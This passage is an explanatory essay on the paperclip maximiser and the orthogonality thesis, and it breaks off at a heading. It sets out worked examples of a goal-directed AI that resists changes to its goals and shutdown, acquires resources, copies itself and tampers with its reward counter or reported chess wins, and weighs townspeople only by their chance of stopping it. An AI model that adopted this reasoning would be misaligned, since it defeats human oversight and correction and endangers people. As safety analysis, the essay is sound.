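# Orthogonality and the paperclip maximiser: why a goal-directed AI need not value human life or companionship

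## The thought experiment and the ideas it rests on

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Philosophers and AI researchers use it to ask whether a machine far more capable than people would come to care about them, or at least want to keep them around. The best-known early version appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which describes a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom wrote that such a machine could have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and that it would resist any attempt to alter that goal. The machine in the paper transforms the Earth, and then increasing portions of space, into paperclip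 factories. The example is now the standard illustration of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent could have more or less any final goal, whatever its level of intelligence.

Bostrom gives the paperclip example as an illustration, not a forecast. It appears in a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies, under the heading that artificial intellects "need not have humanlike motives". His second example is a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity, or one particular person, and which has no desire to revolt or free itself. People are rarely willing slaves, so a reader who pictures a clever machine as a clever person will expect it to resent serving. The same reader will expect a paperclip maximiser to tire of paperclips. In Bostrom's view, both expectations assume a human psychology that the machine need not have.

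Bostrom also grants in the paper that a superintelligence could be better than people at moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and weighing evidence. He still sees reason for concern, because skill at working out what is right does not give the machine its original motivations, which its designers must specify. Much of the later dispute is over whether moral reasoning and motivation are so separate.

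The AI Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a reference entry on an online forum for AI safety researchers, says that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to give a machine that goal and it carries little sense of danger or emotion. If the goal were winning wars, a reader would blame the outcome on the violence already in the goal. Curing cancer is so attractive a goal that it would distract from the argument. The entry notes that the argument still works for such goals. A machine whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could succeed by vaporising everyone who might get it. A machine whose only goal was to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might convert all available matter into computers.

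Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave another reason for using paperclips in a podcast conversation with the writer Sam Harris, which the institute published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). He wanted an object that would be worthless even to someone with the most generous view of what might have value, because no further understanding would reveal a hidden point in it. He meant the example to defeat some people's hope that whatever a superior mind chooses to make will turn out to be worthwhile, even if humans cannot see why.

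### Goals, means and intelligence

Two kinds of goal matter in the argument. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to achieve a final goal. Someone who saves up for a train ticket to visit a sister usually wants the ticket only as a way to see her. If the sister turns up at the door, they no longer need the ticket but still want to see her. We can generally tell whether a goal is final by asking whether the agent would still want it if it no longer helped with anything else.

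People often want something both for its own sake and as a means to something else. A person may enjoy a colleague's company and also need the colleague's help, and may not know which matters more until the project ends. The two are easier to separate in a machine with a single final goal. An older version of *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, describes a maximiser with roughly human abilities that might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start to manufacture them. The money and the factory are instrumental goals. Companionship, meaning lasting company with another mind, could be one too, but only if it led to more paperclips.

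In this debate, "intelligence" means only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In the podcast, Harris defined it as the ability to meet goals across a diverse range of environments, flexibly and without blindly repeating one strategy, and Yudkowsky thought most people in the field would accept that. Yudkowsky refined the definition by imagining that an agent ranks all possible futures from least to most liked. The agent is intelligent to the degree that its actions bring about futures it ranks highly. The definition does not restrict which futures those are.

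This sense of "intelligence" is narrower than the ordinary one, and arguably narrower than Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence, which lists "general wisdom" among the fields where the machine excels. Many people would hesitate to call anyone wise who cared only about paperclips. Someone who insists on the wider sense can say that a paperclip maximiser is not truly intelligent, and may be right about the English word. Yudkowsky answers, in MIRI's transcript, that this changes nothing about the machine. If a powerful system builds vast structures around the sun, those structures exist whether or not we call the system intelligent. What a given kind of computer system does when switched on is an empirical question that no definition can settle.

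That reply is sound, but it applies to both sides. Defining intelligence as skill at reaching goals leaves open whether a highly skilled system could have any goal. It does not show that builders could give such a system any goal they liked, or that the methods they actually use would leave them that choice.

### The decision rule

The current version of LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the imagined agent by how it chooses. Given two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, it always prefers the one that it expects to lead to more paperclips. "Expects" has its technical meaning from probability theory. For each action open to it, the agent lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the number of paperclips in each outcome by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. In symbols, the value of an action *a* is

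E(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × N(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and N(*o*) is the number of paperclips in that outcome.

In an invented example, a maximiser runs a factory beside a river that supplies a town with water. It can leave the river alone or divert all of it to cool more machines, which would make the town uninhabitable. If it tries to divert the river, the townspeople may find out in time and shut down most of the factory.

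| Action | Outcome | Probability | Paperclips | Probability × paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the river alone | Normal production | 0.95 | 1,000,000 | 950,000 |
| Leave the river alone | Machines break down | 0.05 | 600,000 | 30,000 |
| Divert the river | The diversion works | 0.60 | 2,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Divert the river | The townspeople stop it | 0.40 | 100,000 | 40,000 |

Leaving the river alone yields 980,000 expected paperclips and diverting it yields 1,240,000, so the maximiser diverts it. The table has no column for the fate of the town, so the townspeople's lives carry no weight in the calculation. They affect the result only because they might interfere. If they keep a closer watch and the chance that the diversion works falls from 60 to 40 per cent, diverting the river yields only 860,000 expected paperclips, and the maximiser leaves it alone. Diverting the river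 is the better option only when its chance of success is above about 46 per cent.

The machine counts companionship in the same way. If one of the townspeople is an engineer who has talked with it every evening for ten years, those conversations add nothing to either total. If the engineer also repairs the machines, and the factory makes 30,000 more paperclips a year as a result, the total for leaving the river alone rises to 1,010,000, which is still too low. Only help worth more than 260,000 paperclips would change the decision, and a replacement who did the same repairs would be worth just as much.

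Yudkowsky argues that the maximiser does not hate anyone, but that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost. An opportunity cost is what one gives up by not putting a resource to its next best use, and the resources here include the matter in a human body. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted this argument in his reply to a list of claims that Yudkowsky had challenged him to accept or deny. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but complained about the jargon in the rest of the list.

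LessWrong gives a more exact version, in which the agent's utility function is linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. A utility function assigns a score to each possible outcome, and "linear" means that doubling the quantity doubles the score. The billionth paperclip therefore counts for as much as the first. Unlike a human collector, who would at some point have enough paperclips and turn to something else, this agent never has enough, which is a large part of why the story ends with the conversion of planets.

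LessWrong's entry allows the agent to be a bounded maximiser, with limited knowledge and computing power, as long as it prefers whichever of the actions it has evaluated it expects to produce more paperclips. Greater intelligence improves the actions it thinks of and the accuracy of the probabilities it assigns to outcomes, but neither changes N(*o*), the thing it counts. Yudkowsky made the same point without symbols in the podcast. "How many paperclips result if I follow this policy?" is a factual question, and so is which policy leads to a very large number of them. A system that keeps working out the answers and acting on them is already a paperclip maximiser, and it never has to consider what it ought to do.

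The rule also explains why Bostrom's machine would resist a change of goal. The machine evaluates every action by its present goal, including the action of changing that goal. Suppose the engineer offers to alter the machine so that it values company as well as paperclips. The altered machine would spend some of its time and materials on company and make fewer paperclips, so the present machine refuses. This instrumental reason to keep one's present final goals is called goal preservation. Bostrom stated in general terms that an agent whose top goal is X will not rationally become an agent that wants Y if the change would make X less likely.

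In the 2003 paper, Bostrom offered this argument as reassurance that a superintelligence that began with a friendly goal would stay friendly, much as a true friend wants to go on caring about you. The argument depends on the agent having a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, a condition that retellings tend to omit. Bostrom accepted that it need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and shifting plans and may have no top goal. It also need not apply to an AI with similarly competing and shifting motives.

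An agent that maximises an expected total is an idealisation from a particular period. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on the existential risks of AI, describes a shift in the 2000s from loose futurism to arguments built on decision theory. AI research as a whole was also moving towards modelling its systems as rational agents that act to maximise expected value. The paperclip maximiser belongs to that period. It shows clearly what such an agent would do, but it provides no evidence about how closely real AI systems resemble one.

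### Where the idea came from, and two ways to read it

Bostrom presented the 2003 paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that summer. Yudkowsky also claims the idea. Asked in the podcast where it came from, he answered "As far as I know, it's me", then allowed that it "could still be Bostrom". Somebody had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea plausibly began and found no earlier mention of paperclips than his. The earliest known message is one Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list, a forum for futurists, on 11 March 2003, which mentions in passing an intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". A later search of Extropians and of SL4, a list Yudkowsky founded, found nothing earlier. He sent the message about five months before the conference, but conference papers take months to write, so the dates do not show who had the idea first. The two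 men knew each other's work, and Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on other points but credits nobody for the paperclips.

The question of priority matters mainly because the two meant different things. In Bostrom's text, the disaster starts when "a well-meaning team of programmers" makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system. Most people know this version, often simplified so that someone just orders the machine to make paperclips. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) still uses the simpler form, crediting Bostrom and asking the reader to imagine that "we program a superintelligent AI to optimize the production of paperclips".

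Yudkowsky regards the popular version as a distortion. As he recalled it in MIRI's transcript, he was answering someone who had asked what right people have to constrain the path of things smarter than themselves. He worried that an AI would end up with a "randomly rolled" utility function, whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. In this story nobody wants paperclips, and he said the people who build such systems are not foolish enough to ask for them. But it is technically hard to get a particular goal into an AI and keep it there, so the AI ends up pursuing something else. To avoid the association with real paperclips, the AI Alignment Forum renamed its entry "squiggle maximizer", after the molecular shapes. These are tiny because, if every object scores one point, the easiest way to a high score is to make each object as small as it can be while still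 counting as one.

Researchers now describe the difference with two terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), outer alignment and inner alignment. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its goals by hand. They choose a loss function, a formula that scores the system's outputs, and the training process repeatedly adjusts the system's internal settings to improve the score. The trained system may pursue an objective of its own. Outer alignment is the problem of making the formula match what the developers intend, and inner alignment is the problem of making the system's own objective match the formula.

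If developers want to make people happy but their formula counts smiling faces, a system that covers the world in pictures of smiles has done what the formula rewards. This is an outer failure. Yudkowsky raised a similar objection to an early proposal for a superintelligence that would maximise human happiness. Even if the formula measured happiness perfectly, the happy people in every training example might have been in brightly lit rooms, and the system might learn to pursue bright rooms instead. It would score well throughout training, and the problem would appear only later, when it could light empty rooms. This is an inner failure, and Yudkowsky's squiggles are an extreme case of it.

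The claim that the example was about inner alignment from the start rests on Yudkowsky's later account. The surviving message of March 2003 mentions an AI devoted to paperclips but does not explain how it came to be that way, and the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" appeared sixteen years later. Bostrom's paper explicitly describes a mistake by the designers. The popular interpretation is therefore a fair reading of the text most people cite, whatever Yudkowsky had in mind.

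The two readings call for different precautions. On Bostrom's reading, the designers need to choose the goal more carefully. On Yudkowsky's, they could choose it perfectly and still end up with a machine whose goal is to make squiggles, so they would also need a way to check which goal the training had produced. Whether the goal came from a mistake in the specification or an accident of training, a machine with the power to act on it applies the same rule, and the outcome is the same for the people in the town by the river.

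## The case that intelligence can serve almost any goal

The orthogonality thesis got its name in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), nine years after his paperclip paper. Bostrom described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, so moving along one doesn't change the position on the other. One axis represents how capable an agent is, the other represents what it ultimately wants, and each point is an agent that could exist. These possible agents include a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser, as well as highly intelligent machines that only want to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculate the digits of pi for ever.

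Bostrom thinks people who find such machines absurd are judging from a narrow sample. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different minds, but their brains had nearly the same structure, and their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky, who noticed that old science-fiction magazines showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as if aliens would be attracted to the same things as humans. A real alien would have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its young, but a machine need not care about any of these. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article on the AI Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky counts the variety of possible minds as an argument for the thesis, but admits that the argument is very general, because it would support the existence of a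 mind with almost any property.

The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for several exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. Bostrom adds that an agent has a goal only if the goal is connected to how it makes decisions, and making that connection also takes processing power. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will soon lose its intelligence.

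Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defends the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), but says it is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as impressing people who want the agent to be less efficient. An agent also cannot act intelligently on a goal that takes twenty years to check or five planets' worth of material to write down. Armstrong therefore defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is of manageable complexity and does not refer to their intelligence. The goal of making paperclips meets both conditions.

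### Three claims with one name

People use "the orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims. The possibility claim is that a highly intelligent mind with a given goal could exist. The equal-difficulty claim is that such a mind would be no harder to build than an equally intelligent mind with some other goal. The likelihood claim is that somebody will probably build one. The first claim can be true even if the other two are false. For example, a novel without the letter "e" is possible, because Georges Perec wrote one, but it is much harder to write than an ordinary novel, and the next novel published will almost certainly contain the letter.

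Bostrom's definition makes only the possibility claim. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, he warns that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers defend the possibility claim and then proceed as if they had shown that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. It says this makes hostile AI look more probable than the arguments warrant. This criticism is fair, because most of the well-known arguments for the thesis are about what could exist.

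### Hume's view of motivation, and what follows if he was wrong

One objection to the paperclip maximiser is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to believe that destroying a town for paperclips is wrong, and that this belief would stop it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave a reason to reject the second claim. He held that belief alone cannot move anyone to act, and that some desire must be present too. For example, two people in a bar who both believe that the last train leaves in ten minutes may act differently because they want different things. One wants to go home and runs for the train, while the other plans to stay the night and orders another drink.

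Hume applied this to beliefs about what is good as well as to beliefs about trains. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth there is and still need some desire to act on them. His view removes an objection to the possibility claim, but many philosophers reject it, especially those who hold that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation with it. Bostrom therefore describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

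- The agent may have other desires that are strong enough to override the belief. A maximiser could feel some pull towards sparing the town and a much stronger pull towards paperclips.
- High intelligence may not lead to the motivating beliefs in the first place. A machine could become superb at engineering without ever forming a view about what is right.
- Engineers may be able to build a system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, but which still steers towards its goal. A rule about how beliefs produce motives would then not apply to it.

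To rule out all three possibilities, an opponent has to hold that every highly intelligent system must have something like beliefs, must arrive at the moral ones, and must be motivated by them more strongly than by anything else it wants. Some philosophers do hold this demanding position. Bostrom shows that the thesis does not depend on Hume, but he does not prove that any of the three possibilities is real.

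Another objection is that a mind with a pointless goal would be irrational. Bostrom answers it with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. The man cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would, but when he plans ahead, he prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be excellent at planning either way. He could compare dentists, find one who charges less for working without anaesthetic, and book a Tuesday appointment without making an error of fact or logic.

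Bostrom can therefore accept that a fully rational agent would see moral truths and act on them. A paperclip maximiser might lack whatever faculty this requires, and so not be fully rational, but still be extremely good at prediction and planning. This reply relies on using "intelligence" in the narrow sense of skill at finding means to ends. Bostrom chose that sense because this skill is what matters for predicting what a system would do.

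Yudkowsky uses another of Hume's ideas, that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. His argument needs only a weaker version, that we can settle plain questions of fact without first settling what is good. For example, we can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether it is better to be outdoors. A paperclip maximiser needs to answer only questions of fact, so it does not judge the worth of human life when it takes a person apart for materials. Its success would not be evidence that paperclips are as valuable as people, so accepting that such a machine is possible does not commit anyone to moral relativism.

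### Armstrong's argument from ideal agents to real ones

Armstrong tries to avoid the philosophical dispute about motivation by treating the thesis as a mainly empirical question about which motives people could build into a machine. Nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to hold back because people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different. He argues first about agents that are possible only in theory, then about agents that could physically exist, and finally about agents that people could build.

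The main theoretical agent is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learner by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent that takes turns with its environment. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation, such as a camera image, and a number called the reward. AIXI does not know what rules the environment follows. It therefore considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives more weight to shorter programs. In a slightly simplified form, the value of a plan π is

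V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × R(*q*, π),

where the sum runs over the programs *q* that fit the past, ℓ(*q*) is the length of program *q* in bits, and R(*q*, π) is the total future reward that *q* predicts if the agent follows the plan. AIXI chooses the plan with the highest value.

Suppose only two programs still fit AIXI's past observations, and AIXI has one pull of a lever left. The shorter program is 3 bits long, so its weight is 1/8. It predicts a reward of 10 for the left lever and nothing for the right. The longer program is 5 bits long, so its weight is 1/32. It predicts nothing for the left lever and 30 for the right. The left lever's weighted reward is 10/8, or 1.25, and the right lever's is 30/32, or about 0.94. AIXI therefore pulls the left lever, although the right one might give three times the reward.

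AIXI's formula is the same whatever the reward stands for. If engineers connect the reward to a counter at the end of a paperclip production line, AIXI will try to raise the count, and if they connect it to patients' reports of their comfort, AIXI will try to raise the comfort they report. Armstrong first argues that we can turn any measurable goal into a reward in this way, so an ideal reward maximiser can pursue any measurable goal.

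Armstrong calls AIXI the best possible reward maximiser in theory. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) undermines that description. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and some choices of machine make AIXI behave very badly. AIXI can also score close to the minimum on an intelligence scale based on a different machine. Armstrong's argument still holds, because the fault lies in how AIXI forms its expectations. That fault gives no reason to think AIXI would do worse at making paperclips than at pursuing any other goal.

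Making the goal measurable creates a more serious difficulty, because AIXI maximises a number that is only a sign of paperclips. Hutter expects that such an agent might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward, and a machine with a paperclip counter might likewise tamper with the counter. Yudkowsky concedes that it would not be easy to change the design so that it pursued outcomes in the world, such as making massive diamonds.

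Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI to maximise any continuous utility function of its history of actions and observations, without needing a reward. "Continuous" means roughly that events far enough in the future can make only a tiny difference to the score. Without some such condition, there may be no best plan. In their example, an agent scores 1 − 1/*t* if it first presses a button at step *t*. It should press the button at some point, but it always does better to wait one more step. The extension allows far more goals than the original, though the agent still scores its own actions and observations and has no direct access to the paperclips.

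No computer can run AIXI exactly, so Armstrong's second step extends the argument to agents that could physically exist. He imagines asking an AIXI-like being, with its impossible resources, to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the being's goal. The being would design the most effective machine it could. That machine could exist even though its designer could not, so it is the kind of agent Armstrong set out to show is possible.

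This works only if such a machine exists, which is the point in dispute. Armstrong replies by listing what someone who denies that it can exist must believe. On their view, there is some goal G that no efficient real-world system can have. A designer with unlimited intelligence and time would fail to build a system with that goal, and so would a human society with huge resources, strong motivation and a million years to work on it. No pattern of rewards could train such a system, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one. A rich human society determined to achieve G could not pursue it effectively, and neither could any alien society.

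Armstrong says that the later items follow from the first, so they are not separate evidence. Someone who already thinks an efficient paperclip maximiser is impossible will also expect even an ideal designer to fail to design one. The item about human society is more persuasive because we know something about how societies behave. People build pyramids and fight wars over small islands, and they would organise to make paperclips if enough depended on it. Armstrong thinks that denying this runs "counter to everything we know about human nature".

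The last step concerns machines that people could build. If engineers give an AI an explicit utility function, they can replace it with another. Armstrong admits that many designs, including neural networks, have no separate utility function, and he offers other methods for them. One is to copy human motives, which already range from those of saints to those of serial killers. Another is to build a system in two parts, one of which threatens to delete the other unless it pursues G. The threatened part works hard at G, as a person obeys someone holding a gun, and the whole system behaves like an agent whose final goal is G.

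Armstrong considers the view that all machines more intelligent than people would converge on a small set of goals. This would have to happen even when their designers knew about the convergence and tried to stop it, as they would have every reason to do. He quotes a commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. He also points out that if a machine can depart from the goal its designers intended, it might just as well end up with any other goal as with the one that moral philosophers would approve of.

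His best argument is about an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If people can build an oracle, they can connect it to a less intelligent machine with goal G. That machine queries the oracle about the consequences of each available action and picks the action that best serves G. Together the two form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies that such an agent could exist has to deny that people could build an oracle, or say that its predictions would stop working once someone used them for the wrong purpose.

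All of this supports the possibility claim. The oracle argument also gives some support to the equal-difficulty claim, because the same oracle would serve any goal, but it assumes that builders can get accurate prediction separately from motives. Armstrong does not present the argument as a proof about the machines people could build. He draws a weaker conclusion about them, that high intelligence constrains their final goals very little.

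### The argument from payment

People pursue goals they find pointless when somebody pays them. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares build an argument on this fact in *Orthogonality*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, an online supplement to their book. They imagine a competent person who must sell large numbers of titanium cubes to feed a family. This person finds suppliers, learns to run the machines and cuts waste, and does not stop halfway out of boredom unless something less boring would feed the family equally well.

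Everything this person works out about making cubes would be just as true if they wanted the cubes for some other reason. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that for every mind that could make cubes efficiently for a fee, there is another possible mind that would act on the same calculations directly, without having a family or needing a fee. That mind could pass a written exam in ethics and predict exactly which jokes people would laugh at, without its answers affecting what it does.

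Yudkowsky's article includes an earlier version in which aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make many of them, and we would still remember to eat. He uses the example to separate the weak form of the thesis, which is the possibility claim, from a strong form. The strong form is that a mind that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as an equally intelligent mind that makes them for money, and that the first mind's design need not be any more complicated.

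Yudkowsky describes how the strong form could turn out to be false. A mind might keep wanting paperclips only if a blind spot kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and that blind spot might make it worse at reasoning in general. A mind that made paperclips only because it was paid to would not need the blind spot, so it would outperform the first. The strong form would also fail if only a mind with kind goals could keep its goals stable as it improved itself.

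A related worry is that a paid worker brings much more to the job than a desire for money. Curiosity, for example, leads people to discoveries that nobody could have planned. A machine that cared only about paperclips might study nothing else and fall behind. Yudkowsky answers that if studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent maximiser will see this and do so. This is convincing for a mind that already knows enough to recognise useful research, but less so for one that is still learning, which may need some curiosity before it can tell which research is useful.

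The argument from payment therefore strongly supports the possibility claim. It also supports part of the equal-difficulty claim, since it suggests that the finished machine would need no extra parts. It does not show that engineers could build that machine as easily as any other, and it has no bearing on whether they will.

### Why an agent would keep the goal it has

One objection is that a paperclip maximiser might not last, because a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself could choose a better goal. The standard reply is goal preservation, the idea that such a machine would try to keep the goal it has. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he does not want people to die, and he can see that they would die if he took it.

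The same reasoning applies if someone offers to make a paperclip maximiser love friendship instead. The machine expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal, but only 400 if it accepts, because it would then spend most of its time with friends. It judges the offer by its current goal, so it declines. The pleasure its later self would take in friendship does not affect the decision.

The size of the gap matters too. If the person making the offer adds a gift of 700 paperclips, accepting is worth 1,100 and the machine agrees to the change. Bostrom lists several real situations in which an agent may change its final goals. It may adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it and trade with it. It may change a goal because others care what its goals are, or drop part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. It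 may also change because it already wanted to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, tested the argument mathematically. They defined three kinds of agent and found that whether the argument holds depends on how the agent evaluates its future. The table applies their definitions to the offer of friendship, without the gift. The satisfaction scores in the last row are invented.

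| Kind of agent | How it judges the offer | Keeps its goal | Accepts friendship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | By its present goal, knowing that its later self will act differently | 1,000 paperclips | 400 paperclips | Declines |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that its later self will act as it does now | 1,000 paperclips | 1,000 paperclips | Is indifferent |
| Hedonistic | By how well satisfied its later self will be | 60 out of 100 | 90 out of 100 | Accepts |

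A hedonistic agent would do even better by adopting a goal that anything satisfies. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing program that can use a bug in its text interface to replace its goal of winning with a function that always returns the highest score. A hedonistic program makes the replacement and stops trying to win, while a realistic program keeps its goal because it predicts that it would win fewer games after the change. Their theorem does not rule out other kinds of cheating. A realistic program might still tamper with the chessboard software so that it reports wins that never happened.

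Some common learning systems do not meet the conditions for goal preservation. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that "model-free" systems, which learn which actions pay off without predicting what will happen, do not evaluate future scenarios. Other systems, such as those that use Q-learning, do not predict how a change to themselves would affect their later behaviour. A system that learns its goal as it goes along may end up with a goal that favours being changed.

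The argument also fails, as Bostrom granted in 2003, when an agent has no clear final goal. The comparison between 1,000 and 400 is decisive only because the machine is comparing a single quantity. An agent that wanted paperclips on some days and company on others would give different answers on different days. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom adds the example of someone who decides to have a child and expects to love it for its own sake, despite not caring much for children when they make the decision.

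A philosophical objection goes further and denies that rationality requires even an agent with a clear goal to preserve it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons its goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. In an example that a critic adapted from the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. If she does not press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day without pressing it. On the second day she does not paint, but she is not neglecting any goal because she no longer wants a blue wall.

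The objection has some support in philosophy. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* calls the "wide-scope" reading of instrumental rationality, a person who wants an end but does not intend the necessary means can become consistent by giving up the end. The critic replies that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button even though she still wants the wall to be blue and pressing the button is necessary for that.

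Both sides describe a possible agent. An agent that scores the whole future by its present goal will press the button, while one that scores each day by the goal it has that day has no such reason to press it. The paperclip maximiser is, by definition, the first kind. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes only the idea that instrumental rationality is enough by itself to make an agent keep its goals, as one of its authors explained in an online discussion. The author found it plausible that AI systems might keep their goals for other reasons.

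Goal preservation strengthens the possibility claim because it shows how an odd goal could survive in a mind that can change it. It protects a mistaken goal as firmly as a friendly one, and Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct the mistake.

### From possible to easy or likely

Few defenders of the thesis believe all goals are equally easy to build into a machine. Bostrom thinks it is "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi than one that values human welfare, because the first goal is much simpler. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect, based on how developers train current systems, that training will produce complicated and strange preferences that nobody intended. They say that any method of making AI will favour some preferences over others, but they treat this as a separate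 question from the orthogonality thesis.

Yudkowsky's article also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives some weight to the idea that only certain goals can remain stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself. This might be because training can properly check only goals about the AI's own sense data. If so, the equal-difficulty claim would be false, but that would give no reason to expect a kind machine, since the unstable goals might include the human-friendly ones.

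The likelihood claim needs evidence about who will build advanced AI and how. Armstrong expects particular teams to build the first such systems, using particular methods and aiming at a narrow range of goals. For those teams, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence will not supply good goals if they fail to. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a similarly modest version, in which training a very capable system does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal, such as human welfare. That is a reason to avoid extreme confidence about the system before its release, but it does not make paperclips a probable outcome. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* disputes even the modest version as a guide to real minds, arguing that living things learn what they need to survive and flourish, so their intelligence has values in it from the start.

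## Why an AI with no ill will could still destroy people

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, so by itself it gives no reason to expect a machine that cares only about paperclips to do harm. Such a machine might sit in a shed and bend scrap wire until the wire ran out. The argument for danger also needs instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources.

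### What almost any goal requires

The idea comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) described "drives" that advanced AI systems of any design will have "unless explicitly counteracted". His main example is a robot built to play chess. As he explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the robot can't play any more games once someone switches it off, so its goal gives it a reason to try hard to stay on, even if nobody programmed it to fear death. It would also try to steal resources and copy itself onto other machines, behaving like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

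Omohundro also expected such systems to move towards the paperclip maximiser's decision rule, which is to maximise the expected value of a single utility function. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel without becoming better off. A machine that can rewrite itself has reason to remove weaknesses like this one, and a machine without any would follow the maximiser's rule. Bostrom is more cautious about a similar argument for consistent beliefs. An agent with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it never expects to meet one, becoming consistent may not be worth the effort.

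Bostrom's 2012 paper claims that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom dislikes calling these pursuits "drives" because the word suggests an urge. Most people fill in their tax returns without any urge to do so, because the trouble that follows if they don't would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

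Besides goal preservation, Bostrom's list contains survival, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, each with qualifications. Software can copy itself, so it may not need to preserve a particular computer as long as something with the same goal carries on. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need more intelligence, and some organisms can do with less. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. Technology also has to be better for the agent in question. Handloom weavers had good reason to oppose mechanised looms, which made their skills worthless.

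Resources matter most for the fate of people. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of Omohundro's argument, starts from the observation that most goals require physical and computational resources and that having more usually allows a better result. Bostrom argues that a machine could keep finding uses for more, even if it wanted none of the status, friends and mates for which people largely pile up wealth. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, including backup copies and defences, and they would also become easy to collect. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds, so a single successful launch could eventually colonise a large part of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about events on its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to build computers for planning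 and barriers for protection.

### From paperclips to people

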